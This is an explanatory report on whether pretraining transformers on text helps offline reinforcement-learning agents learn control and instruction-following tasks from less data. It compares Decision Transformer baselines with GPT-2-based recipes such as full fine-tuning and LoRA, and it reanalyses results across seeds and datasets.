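# Does pretraining on language help agents learn new decision tasks with less data?

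## What would it mean for language pretraining to help an agent?

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a large body of text, to predict what comes next. Since 2022, researchers have trained such networks further to choose actions for a simulated robot, a video game player, or an assistant in a virtual home. They want to know whether a network first trained on text learns the new task from fewer examples than one that starts from random numbers.

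Language pretraining is worth studying because agents that learn a task from scratch tend to need far more practice than any person gets. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of AlphaZero, a board-game program that played 140 million games of Go. A robot arm or a hospital cannot produce experience at that rate, whereas text is plentiful and anyone can download a network already trained on it.

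The idea of transfer is older than language models. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) described it as using experience from one task to improve learning in a related but different one. Predicting the next word of an encyclopedia and keeping a one-legged robot upright hardly seem related, which is much of what makes the subject interesting.

### Policies, rewards and recorded data

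At each step an agent receives a description of the current state, picks an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The rule that picks the action is the policy, written π(a|s): the probability of action a in state s. In all the work discussed here the policy is a neural network. One recorded run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. Reinforcement learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

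$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where τ is a trajectory that the policy produces and T is its length. (Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor.) The designer of the task decides what earns reward. A running robot may earn some at every step for its speed. Other tasks pay only on success and give zero otherwise, which makes the reward sparse and the learning harder, since most of what the agent does gets no comment.

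In classic reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens, adjusts its policy and acts again. Offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains a policy on a fixed dataset that some other policy collected, and the new policy acts in the environment only after training. The main difficulty is what they call distributional shift. When the new policy acts, its choices lead to states that the dataset hardly covers, and it has had no chance to learn what works there.

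Imitation learning is a simpler, related setting that uses no reward. The network learns to predict what an expert did in each situation. Several of the experiments with household tasks and written instructions work this way. In both settings, the experimenter fixes the amount of task data in advance, so two networks can train on exactly the same examples.

### Control as next-token prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given all those before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product

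$$P(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and training adjusts the network's weights so that real text becomes more probable. Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture whose layers compute, for each position in a sequence, how much weight to put on every earlier position. Nothing in that machinery is specific to words.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, used this to turn control into the same kind of problem. They rewrote each trajectory as a sequence and trained a transformer to fill in the actions. The trick is in what they put before each action. In place of the reward just received, they wrote the sum of all the rewards still to come, the return-to-go:

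$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If a four-step run earns rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, its returns-to-go are 3, 3, 3 and 2. The trajectory then becomes a chain of triples, one for each step, with the return-to-go first, the state second and the action last:

$$\tau = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T), \qquad x_t = (\hat{R}_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Small input layers convert each return, state and action into a vector of the transformer's input size. The transformer processes a window of recent steps and predicts each action from everything before it in that window. Training is ordinary supervised learning that reduces the error between the predicted and recorded actions. Unlike most other offline reinforcement learning methods, the Decision Transformer doesn't have to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring.

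At test time there are no recorded future rewards to sum, so the user sets the first return-to-go to the total that the agent should achieve. The network then outputs an action consistent with a run that earns that total. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a shortest-path problem, in which the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal on a graph. The training data are random walks, most of them long, but when the user asks for the highest possible return, the network produces short paths because it has learned which moves tend to go with which totals.

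If one recorded run goes from A to B and another from B to C, an agent should be able to combine them into a route from A to C. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls this ability stitching. The Decision Transformer learns which actions went with which totals within single runs, and it has no dedicated way to join parts of different runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the method's central limitation. The Decision Transformer is the usual baseline in the later results, so a pretrained network that beats it may not beat the best offline method available.

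Once control has this form, the body of a language model can be used for it with few changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, already listed language pretraining among the ways of improving Decision Transformers, and research on it continues. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach from one task at a time to many, and uses the same language model to generate extra training trajectories.

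### The test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulators. The most common tasks are three locomotion tasks from D4RL, a collection of offline datasets that Fu and colleagues assembled. Hopper is a one-legged robot, HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional two-legged runner, and Walker2d is a two-legged walker. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the goal as running as fast as possible without falling, for at most 1,000 steps. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still includes all three among its tests.

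Each robot comes with several datasets, named for the skill of the policy that produced them. For "medium", Fu and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. "Medium-replay" contains everything such a policy did in training until it reached that level, including its mistakes. It is much smaller, with 200,920 steps for Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other two robots in the original release. For HalfCheetah, that is about a hundred full-length runs. "Medium-expert" mixes equal parts of expert and weaker behaviour, for a total of two million steps.

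In Kitchen, also part of D4RL, a simulated robot arm has to put a microwave, a kettle, cabinets and a light into a particular final arrangement. Its "complete" dataset has only 3,680 steps of human demonstration. The "mixed" dataset has 136,950, but none of its runs completes the whole task, so the agent has to piece together a solution from partial ones. Atari is a set of old video games in which the agent receives the screen as pixels. Chen and colleagues trained on 1% of a large archive of recorded play, which is half a million steps per game. Meta-World is a set of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

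The other two environments involve language. *VirtualHome* (2018) is a simulated household in which activities take the form of short programs. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) translated its goals into English, so that a formal goal of two apples in the fridge became "put two apples inside the fridge", and also described the visible objects and past actions in words. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a flat grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent receives the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it and an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". There are 19 levels of increasing difficulty, and the grammar allows about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different instructions.

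Language pretraining would have to help an agent differently in BabyAI than in Hopper. BabyAI is a worded task, meaning that its goals are given in language. Hopper is wordless, since the agent receives only a list of joint angles and speeds. It is easy to imagine how pretraining could help with a worded task. Ordinary writing often describes apples going into fridges and people opening doors before walking through them, so a network that has fitted those sentences starts with useful associations among the words in the goal. In Hopper, the language model's vocabulary goes unused, and new input layers with random starting weights take its place. Any benefit from pretraining has to come from the remaining layers, which must be useful for a sequence of joint angles. Transfer to wordless tasks is therefore more surprising, which is why it drew attention when *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement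 Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) reported it for control tasks and games "that have no relations to language".

Whether a task counts as worded or wordless depends more on the set-up than on the simulator. Meta-World is usually wordless, but *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes it worded by adding a text encoder that supplies task information. Li and colleagues did the reverse by replacing the words in VirtualHome with arbitrary integers.

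Raw rewards from different simulators are on incomparable scales, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A random policy scores 0 and the reference expert scores 100. On HalfCheetah, for example, the expert earns a total reward of about 12,135 and a random policy about −280, so a policy that earns 5,232 scores 44.4. Scores can exceed 100 because a policy can outperform the reference. A score of 100 represents a policy trained to a high level by trial and error on the locomotion tasks, an estimate of the best possible score on Kitchen, and a professional human player on Atari. The Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Seaquest, both Atari games, and such a wide spread makes an average over games nearly meaningless. For BabyAI and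 VirtualHome, researchers usually report a plain success rate instead.

### Four different claims

"Pretraining helps" can mean at least four things, and papers on the subject slide easily from one to another.

The weakest form of help is faster convergence, where the pretrained network reaches its plateau after fewer training steps or hours. Reid and colleagues count a network as converged once it comes within two normalised points of the best score. In offline training, faster convergence saves computing time but no data, because both networks have the full dataset from the start and the pretrained one simply passes over it fewer times. The two savings get confused because the standard measures of transfer come from learning by trial, where further training usually brings fresh experience. In that setting, "time to threshold", one of the measures in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement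 Learning* (2020), tracks data as well as time.

The measured benefit of pretraining also depends on whether the pretraining itself is counted. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which counts only training on the target task, from strong transfer, which also counts the earlier training. Speed-ups from language pretraining look good by the first measure but could easily vanish by the second, although someone who downloads a finished model has some reason to leave the pretraining out.

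Pretraining improves the final score if, when both networks train on the same data until they stop improving, the pretrained one performs better. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) follows Taylor and Stone in measuring this separately from learning speed. The distinction matters because a network can learn faster at first and still end with the same score as the other.

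The claim in the title of this report is the third: the same score from fewer trajectories. BabyAI's designers built their platform around it. They define sample efficiency as the smallest number of demonstrations with which an agent reaches 99% success, and Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020), in *BabyAI 1.1*, keep that number separate from the success rate itself. To compare two starting points one can take a ratio, the data-saving factor:

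$$F(s) = \frac{D_{\text{scratch}}(s)}{D_{\text{pretrained}}(s)}$$

where D(s) is the amount of task data that a network needs to reach score s. A factor of 3 means that the pretrained network gets there with a third of the data. A factor below 1 means that pretraining did harm.

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues provide figures for a worked example, though they pretrained on other BabyAI levels rather than on text. From scratch, an agent needed between 204,000 and 241,000 demonstrations to master a level about picking up objects by location. After pretraining on a simpler level, about going to a named object, it needed 71,000 to 89,000. Taking the midpoints, F is about 2.8. But when they pretrained on a maze with a single object, where the agent could ignore the instruction, the demonstrations needed for another level rose from roughly 375,000 to 523,000, so F is about 0.7. Estimating these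 numbers takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained agents on a series of dataset sizes, each about 15% larger than the last, and fitted a curve to find where the success rate crossed 99%.

The factor also has no single value for a given pair of tasks. Hernandez and colleagues measured a close forerunner of it, the "effective data multiplier", for networks that trained on English and then on Python code, with prediction error in place of a score. When code was scarce, their results fitted

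$$\text{multiplier} \approx \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{D_F^{\,1-\alpha}}$$

where N is the number of weights, D_F is the amount of code and k, α and β are fitted constants. With their α of 0.18, ten times more code cuts the multiplier by a factor of between six and seven. A network of 40 million weights with only 300,000 characters of code performed as if it had about a thousand times as much. At the other end, small networks with ample code did worse for having been pretrained, as if the earlier training had set too hard to reshape. Hernandez and colleagues caution that they don't know whether any of this carries over to reinforcement learning. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a data-saving factor that comes without a dataset size attached.

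A higher final score therefore cannot be converted into a saving in data without the rest of the curve. Gaining five points might take ten times the data where the curve is nearly flat, but only a tenth more where it is still steep. If the network trained from scratch never reaches the higher score, even with the whole dataset, the experiment gives only a lower bound on F.

The fourth claim concerns out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from all the training tasks in some stated way. Li and colleagues test two kinds in VirtualHome. In "novel scenes", objects turn up in odd places, such as apples in the dishwasher. In "novel tasks", the goal combines things that never occurred together in a training goal. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but never a plate in the fridge. Pretraining helped on novel tasks but not on tasks like those in training, so testing only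 the familiar tasks would have missed the benefit. On the familiar tasks, the network trained from scratch succeeded 90.8% of the time and the pretrained one 87.6%. On novel tasks, the network trained from scratch succeeded 47.0% of the time and the pretrained one 58.2%.

### What to compare with

All four claims are comparative, so their meaning depends on the baseline. At minimum, the pretrained agent should be compared with the same network trained from random weights, with the same inputs, data and tuning. Comparing it with a different agent isn't enough, because changes in architecture alone can produce gains as large as those claimed for pretraining. Hui and colleagues made three minor changes to the BabyAI agent, without pretraining, and cut the experience it needed to learn by trial and error by up to a factor of three. Li and colleagues' headline improvement of 43.6% on novel tasks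 is over agents with different architectures. The gain over their own network without the pretrained weights is 11.2 percentage points.

A comparison with random initialisation can also be unfair. In *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the full system uses a language model whose billion weights stay frozen while training adds small corrections to them, a technique called LoRA. As a control, the same paper replaces the pretrained weights with random ones and freezes those. This control scored 917 on Meta-World, while a Decision Transformer with 0.6 million weights, all trainable, scored 1,218 using a separate pretrained text encoder. A frozen random network is a weak baseline because the small corrections have to work with random features. A fair control would train all of the random network's weights.

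If a pretrained network outperforms one that starts from random weights in a fair comparison, that shows only that some earlier training helped, not that the text mattered. Testing that requires pretraining the same network in the same way on meaningless sequences, such as random symbols. In some experiments, this control has produced gains close to those from real text. If a network pretrained on random symbols needs as few trajectories to learn Hopper as one pretrained on English, pretraining still saves data, but the saving doesn't come from English.

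## How is a network trained on text turned into a policy?

The conversion replaces the language model's input and output layers and keeps the transformer blocks between them. Most of the experiments use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its input layer is a table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the network looks up the vectors for the text it receives. Its output layer turns the network's final vectors into a probability for every token. Neither layer works for a list of joint angles, so the experimenter removes both. The remaining blocks turn one sequence of vectors into another of the same width. In GPT-2 small, they hold about 85 million of the 124 million weights, and nearly all the rest are in the vocabulary table.

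Each block begins with attention, which Reid and colleagues write as

$$\text{Attention}(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q(x)K(x)^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)V(x)$$

Here Q, K and V are learned matrices that turn each vector into a query, a key and a value, and n is the width of the vectors. The match between one position's query and another's key sets how much weight the first position puts on the second. The softmax makes those weights sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 such blocks, and each block runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

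### A worked example

In Hopper, the one-legged robot, a state is 11 numbers and an action is three. The return-to-go is a single number. GPT-2 small works with vectors of 768 numbers, so the experimenter adds three input layers that stretch each quantity to that width:

$$u(\hat{R}_t) = W_R \hat{R}_t + b_R, \qquad u(s_t) = W_s s_t + b_s, \qquad u(a_t) = W_a a_t + b_a$$

W_R, W_s and W_a each have 768 rows. W_R has one column, W_s has 11 and W_a has three. Each matrix produces one vector per timestep, and the model adds a further vector to each one to mark the timestep. Twenty timesteps therefore give 60 vectors, which enter the blocks just as 60 tokens of text would.

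A mask stops every position from drawing on later ones. The output at the position of state s_t therefore depends on the current return-to-go, the current state and everything before them, but not on the action that comes next. A new output layer, the action head, reduces that 768-number vector to three numbers, the predicted action a′_t. One pass through the network yields 20 predictions, and training reduces their squared error against the recorded actions:

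$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}} = \sum_{t} \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert_2^2$$

The new layers for Hopper have only about 16,000 weights, not counting the timestep vectors. The layers start with random weights, so at first the blocks receive vectors unlike any they received during pretraining on text.

At test time, the window moves forward one step after each action. A full run lasts up to 1,000 steps, so each action depends on at most the latest 2% of it.

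Other tasks need different input layers. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a three-layer convolutional network, a standard image processor, to turn each Atari screen into a vector. When a task includes text, the model can keep its vocabulary table. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses that table to embed a written task description, which it puts before the 60 numeric vectors.

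Writing the numbers out as text would match the kind of input the blocks were trained on, and Shi and colleagues tried something close to this. They sorted each number into one of 512 bins, treated each bin as a token, and started its vector from the pretrained vectors for digits. A Hopper timestep then takes 15 tokens instead of three. The method worked with the full datasets but did poorly with small ones, where pretraining is supposed to help. They suspected that it generalised badly.

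### Retraining every weight

Reid and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights. They used GPT-2 small and their own language model, ChibiT, which has the same dimensions as the original Decision Transformer (three blocks, a width of 128 and 596,000 weights). They pretrained ChibiT for six hours on Wikipedia articles containing about 100 million tokens.

They suspected that the mismatch between the new input vectors and the old word vectors was holding the network back, so they added a loss to bring the two closer together:

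$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = -\sum_{i} \max_{j} \mathcal{C}(I_i, E_j), \qquad \mathcal{C}(z_1, z_2) = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert \, \lVert z_2 \rVert}$$

The I_i are the input vectors for returns, states and actions, and the E_j are word vectors. The cosine similarity C is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss falls as each input vector aligns with the word vector most similar to it, whatever that word means. The state of a falling Hopper could end up next to "Tuesday" as easily as next to "fall", so the inputs take on the geometry of the word vectors but not the meanings of the words. To save computation, Reid and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into clusters and used the cluster centres as the E_j. When they averaged the similarities instead of taking the largest, training did not converge.

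They also kept training the network to predict text. The complete objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\cos} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

where L_MSE is the squared error on actions and L_LM is the language loss. The weight λ₁ started at 0.1 or 0.2, and λ₂ at 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Both shrank to zero over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, so for the last 95% of training the network only had to predict actions.

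### Freezing the model and adding small corrections

Shi and colleagues call their recipe LaMo, short for Language Models for Motion Control. It keeps the pretrained blocks fixed and adapts them by LoRA, which adds a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix W₀:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In GPT-2 small, the query, key and value matrices are each 768 by 768, or about 590,000 weights. LaMo's B is 768 by 16 and its A is 16 by 768, about 25,000 weights in total. BA is also 768 by 768, but it can change the original matrix in only 16 independent directions. LoRA normally starts B at zero so that training begins from exactly the pretrained network.

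The corrections to three matrices in each of 12 blocks contain about 885,000 weights in total, which matches the 0.7% of the transformer that Shi and colleagues report as trainable. They report a higher count for the whole policy, 3.5 million of 128 million, because the new layers at both ends are also trained.

LaMo also makes the input layers deeper. Each is a small multilayer network,

$$u(x_t) = W^{(1)}\,\text{GELU}\!\left(W^{(0)} x_t\right) + \omega(t)$$

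where x_t is a return-to-go, state or action and ω(t) is the timestep vector. GELU is a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and damps negative ones. Without it, the two matrices would collapse into one. Shi and colleagues made an exception for Hopper, whose states and actions are so short that they kept linear layers, so the worked example above holds for both recipes.

The training objective has one extra term:

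$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{decision}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$$

For the language term, Shi and colleagues temporarily restore the network's original word layers and train on Wikipedia text. They set the term's weight, λ, to 0, 0.1 or 1, depending on the task.

| | Reid and colleagues | Shi and colleagues (LaMo) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | ChibiT or GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small; GPT-2 medium for two Kitchen datasets |
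| Input layers | Linear | Multilayer, except for Hopper |
| Transformer blocks | All weights train | Frozen, with LoRA on queries, keys and values |
| Extra losses | Cosine and language, both zero after 5,000 steps | Language, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 1 |
| Reported score | With early stopping | Average over the last 20,000 of 100,000 steps |

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Freezing all the blocks and training only the new layers is the most direct test of whether features learned from text are good enough for control without further training. When Reid and colleagues froze ChibiT's blocks, its scores on the medium datasets fell from 43.3 to 26.4 on HalfCheetah, from 77.8 to 63.3 on Walker2d and from 82.1 to 57.7 on Hopper. All three are below the scores of a Decision Transformer trained from scratch, so ChibiT's features were not good enough in this test. The test was harsh, though,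 because only the new layers could adapt to the task, and with a width of only 128, those for Hopper have fewer than 3,000 weights.

Shi and colleagues ran the same test on the much larger GPT-2 and also found that freezing everything did worse than adding LoRA. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA too. They attribute this to overfitting, where the network fits the recorded actions more and more closely while its behaviour in the environment gets worse. Both groups agree that the blocks need some adjustment, but they disagree on whether changing every weight is a good way to do it.

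Replacing LaMo's multilayer input networks with linear ones also lowered its scores. On Walker2d, the linear version did reasonably well early in training and then declined. The benefit of a deeper input network has no obvious connection to language, since a network trained from scratch could use one too.

The extra losses made little difference in ChibiT. Its average score over the three robots fell by 0.7 points without the cosine loss and by 0.3 without the language loss. Replacing the pretrained position vectors with random ones lowered the average somewhat more. Scores on Hopper alone varied by 4.6 points between training runs, so the effects of the two losses are too small to distinguish from chance. These results hardly support adding either loss, although Reid and colleagues describe the combination as a consistent improvement.

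In LaMo, the language loss mattered mainly in Kitchen, where the policy's score dropped during training without it but held up and stayed above the baselines with it. In other environments, the loss preserved the network's ability to predict text but did not raise scores significantly. It probably helped in Kitchen because the "complete" dataset is so small that even the LoRA corrections can overfit, and predicting Wikipedia text at the same time limits how much they can change. If so, the loss works as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages overfitting, and its success is not evidence that Wikipedia contains information useful for the Kitchen tasks.

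### Why full fine-tuning worked in one case and failed in the other

Differences in the number of trainable weights and the amount of training data explain much of the disagreement. ChibiT has 596,000 weights, and a medium dataset has a million steps. Shi and colleagues reran the full fine-tuning recipe as a baseline, but they used GPT-2, with 125 million trainable weights, and often only a small fraction of the data.

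Their results fit this explanation. On the full medium datasets for the three robots, full fine-tuning and LaMo had similar averages of 61.6 and 63.3. With 0.5% of the data, or about 5,000 steps per robot, full fine-tuning averaged 44.7 and LaMo 54.3. On the complete Kitchen dataset, full fine-tuning scored 21.7, far below the 52.8 of a Decision Transformer trained from scratch. The comparison is rough because the two recipes also differ in their input layers.

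The groups also measured success differently. Reid and colleagues used early stopping, so a policy could be scored near its peak even if it would have declined with more training. Shi and colleagues averaged scores over the last fifth of training, which penalises a late decline. When they rescored the Kitchen results using each run's three best checkpoints, full fine-tuning's average over two datasets rose from 21 to 37, but the Decision Transformer reached 60. Late overfitting therefore explains part, but not most, of full fine-tuning's poor performance in Kitchen.

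For offline learning, averaging scores over the end of training is probably fairer than reporting the best checkpoint. Finding that checkpoint requires running each candidate in the environment, which offline learning is usually meant to avoid. Without those runs, a recipe with a steady score is more useful in practice than one with a higher peak whose best checkpoint can't be identified.

### What the choice of recipe means for crediting text

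The ChibiT experiment isolates the effect of pretraining fairly well. ChibiT and the Decision Transformer have the same architecture and size, and the extra losses had little effect, so the difference in score comes almost entirely from the starting weights. But further training then changed all of those weights. The finished policy may retain features learned from Wikipedia, or pretraining may just have given the weights a scale and arrangement that work well for further training. Pretraining on something other than language might do the same.

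Freezing keeps the weights learned from text in the finished policy. But LaMo also differs from the Decision Transformer in several other ways, including its size, its input networks and its use of LoRA, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Shi and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept all of LaMo except the pretraining. They gave the blocks random weights, froze them, and trained the LoRA corrections and the new layers as before.

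| Average normalised score | LaMo | Same, with random frozen blocks | Decision Transformer from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three locomotion robots, 12 datasets | 58.8 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Kitchen and Reacher2d, 9 datasets | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.3 |

Reacher2d is a simulated arm that has to touch a target. The random version beat the Decision Transformer by a wide margin. Only about a third of LaMo's lead over the Decision Transformer depends on pretraining on the locomotion tasks, and a little under two fifths on the other tasks. The rest comes from changes that don't require training on text.

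The gain from pretraining also varied between robots. On Hopper, averaged over four dataset sizes, LaMo scored 64.2 and the random version 52.9. On HalfCheetah, both scored about 41. Most of the average gain of about five points across the three robots therefore came from Hopper.

Random frozen blocks can do worse than a small Decision Transformer, as they did on Meta-World in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, where they also had to process the task descriptions. The small Decision Transformer, which used a separate text encoder, achieved about 61% of the full system's improvement over an earlier method. So even when the task was described in words, much of the improvement did not require a language model to choose the actions.

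To test their own recipe, Reid and colleagues trained every weight of randomly initialised networks with up to 84 million weights. These networks tended to score lower as they grew, whereas pretrained networks tended to score higher. Pretraining may therefore make large networks usable on small datasets. That would be a benefit, but a large pretrained network would then need to outperform a smaller one trained from scratch.

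### Later variants

Newer recipes mostly keep LaMo's design of frozen blocks, LoRA and new input layers, but few have been compared with it directly. Yang and Xu (2024), in *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer*, started from DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2 with 82 million weights, and went back to linear input layers. They trained on many tasks at once and identified the current task by putting five recorded steps from it in front of each trajectory. They replaced the language loss with one that makes these prompts easier to tell apart by task.

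Yang and Xu compared their method with Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer that uses the same kind of prompt without a language model. On a task in which HalfCheetah must run in a given direction, the better version of their method earned a return of 952, compared with 934 for Prompt-DT. On Meta-World's reaching task, it earned 528, compared with 692 for Prompt-DT. Yang and Xu suggest that the gap between language and robot control may explain the Meta-World result. These results show that the LaMo outline does not guarantee an improvement when the task changes.

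The most recent variant, *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), is the multi-task system that puts a written description before the numbers. It freezes Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1.24 billion weights, and trains only 3.79 million weights in its policy stage. Each of its input networks has a single layer, so LaMo's deeper ones have not become standard. Its baselines include neither LaMo nor the full fine-tuning recipe. In tests that removed one component at a time, using 5% of the data, most of the gain came from the extra trajectories that the language model generates. Leaving them out cut the return on the HalfCheetah direction task from 521.5 to 359.6. Starting the policy's LoRA corrections from random values, instead of those learned while training the generator, cut it only to 514.9.

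One later recipe does have a direct test against LaMo. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that some of GPT-2's attention heads put nearly all their weight on the latest input and went on doing so after fine-tuning. That suits locomotion, where the current state contains most of what matters, but it is a handicap in a maze. They added a small trainable gate that scales the contribution of each head:

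$$y(e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i(e)\,\text{Head}_i(e), \qquad G(e) = \text{softmax}(W_g e)$$

Here e is the input vector at a position and N is the number of heads. Over nine locomotion datasets, the gated network averaged 79.0, LaMo 77.9 and the Decision Transformer 75.3. In the two larger mazes, where LaMo took longer routes than the network trained from scratch, the gate removed most or all of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues added the same gate to a Decision Transformer with random starting weights, its locomotion average stayed at about 75, so the gate helped only when the heads were pretrained.

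## Does reading text improve control tasks that contain no words?

Reid and colleagues first claimed that pretraining on text helps with control tasks that contain no words. They compared three networks on nine D4RL datasets, the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The Decision Transformer, which was not pretrained, averaged 74.7. ChibiT, a small network they pretrained on Wikipedia, averaged 78.3, and GPT-2 averaged 80.1. On four Atari games, both pretrained networks scored about as well as the Decision Transformer or somewhat better.

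Reid and colleagues also reported that pretraining made training three to six times faster. On Walker2d, ChibiT converged in 43 minutes, while the Decision Transformer took 3 hours and 14 minutes. They looked forward to a future in which "everyone should use a pre-trained language model for offline RL".

ChibiT's gain of 3.6 points was very uneven across datasets. On Hopper's medium dataset it scored 82.1, against 67.6 for the Decision Transformer, which accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. The averages come from only three training runs per dataset, although an appendix compares ChibiT and the Decision Transformer over ten. Each run has its own seed, a number that fixes random choices such as some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so "three seeds" means three runs of the same recipe that differ only by chance.

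### Repeating the comparison with 20 seeds

Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They mainly studied pretraining on random symbols, and used a network pretrained on Wikipedia for comparison. They used Reid and colleagues' code, kept the settings the same wherever possible, and added a fourth robot, the four-legged Ant, bringing the total to 12 datasets. They trained each network 20 times on each dataset, for 100,000 updates each time. An update is one adjustment of the weights after the network has processed a small batch of examples.

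Every 5,000 updates, they ran the policy on the robot ten times and recorded its average score. Their main measure is the mean of the last four of these scores. By that measure, the Decision Transformer averaged 67.7 and the Wikipedia network 69.9. The 2.2-point gain breaks down as follows.

| Gain from Wikipedia pretraining, in normalised points | Medium-expert | Medium-replay | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
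| Hopper | +13.0 | +4.7 | +0.2 |
| HalfCheetah | −1.0 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| Walker2d | −2.3 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Ant | +6.9 | −2.8 | −0.5 |

Half of the total gain comes from Hopper's medium-expert data. The average gain over the other 11 datasets is 1.2 points. On the four medium datasets, pretraining made almost no difference, even on Hopper, where ChibiT had originally done well.

Some of the larger gains also depend on which Decision Transformer runs serve as the baseline. Wang and colleagues report a second batch of these runs in an appendix. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the second batch averaged 55.4, compared with 49.2 for the first. The Wikipedia network scored 55.2, so its six-point gain over the first batch disappears if the second is the baseline. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the second batch scored lower than the first (73.6 against 81.0), so using it as the baseline would make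 the gain even larger.

### How large is the gain next to the spread between runs?

On a typical dataset, the standard deviation across seeds was about 5.5 points for both networks, so a gain of 2.2 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who trained each network once would see the pretrained one beat the Decision Transformer only about six times in ten.

The average of many runs is much more precise than a single run. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the average gain follows from the published standard deviations σ:

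$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{12} \frac{\sigma_{d,\text{DT}}^2 + \sigma_{d,\text{Wiki}}^2}{20}} \approx 0.6$$

Here d runs over the 12 datasets and 20 is the number of seeds. The gain is more than three times this error, so pretraining on Wikipedia very probably raises the average score a little on these datasets after 100,000 updates.

It is harder to say whether it would help on a new robot. For that, the relevant variation is between datasets, where the gain ranged from −2.8 to 13.0. If the 12 datasets are treated as a sample of possible tasks, the standard error of the average gain rises to about 1.3, and 2.2 points is less than twice that. (Even this is generous, because three datasets from the same robot are not three independent tasks.)

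### Why the two estimates differ

The original gain of 3.6 and the later gain of 2.2 are not directly comparable because they were measured on different sets of robots and scored differently. Wang and colleagues also published each run's best score from any evaluation, which is closer to the early stopping that Reid and colleagues used. Limiting Wang and colleagues' results to the nine datasets that both groups used gives a closer comparison.

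| Nine shared datasets | Seeds | Score taken | Decision Transformer | Pretrained on Wikipedia | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | 3 | With early stopping | 74.7 | 78.3 | 3.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | Best evaluation | 73.8 | 74.7 | About 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | Last four evaluations | 59.5 | 62.0 | 2.5 |

Three groups' scores for the baseline, the Decision Transformer, agree to within a point, so a poor baseline is probably not the problem. Reid and colleagues copied their baseline scores from Chen and colleagues, who had used their own code, but got 74.5 when they ran the model themselves. Wang and colleagues got 73.8. ChibiT's score, however, was 3.6 points lower in the larger experiment. Over a third of that shortfall came from Hopper's medium dataset, where its best evaluations averaged 70.4, down from 82.1.

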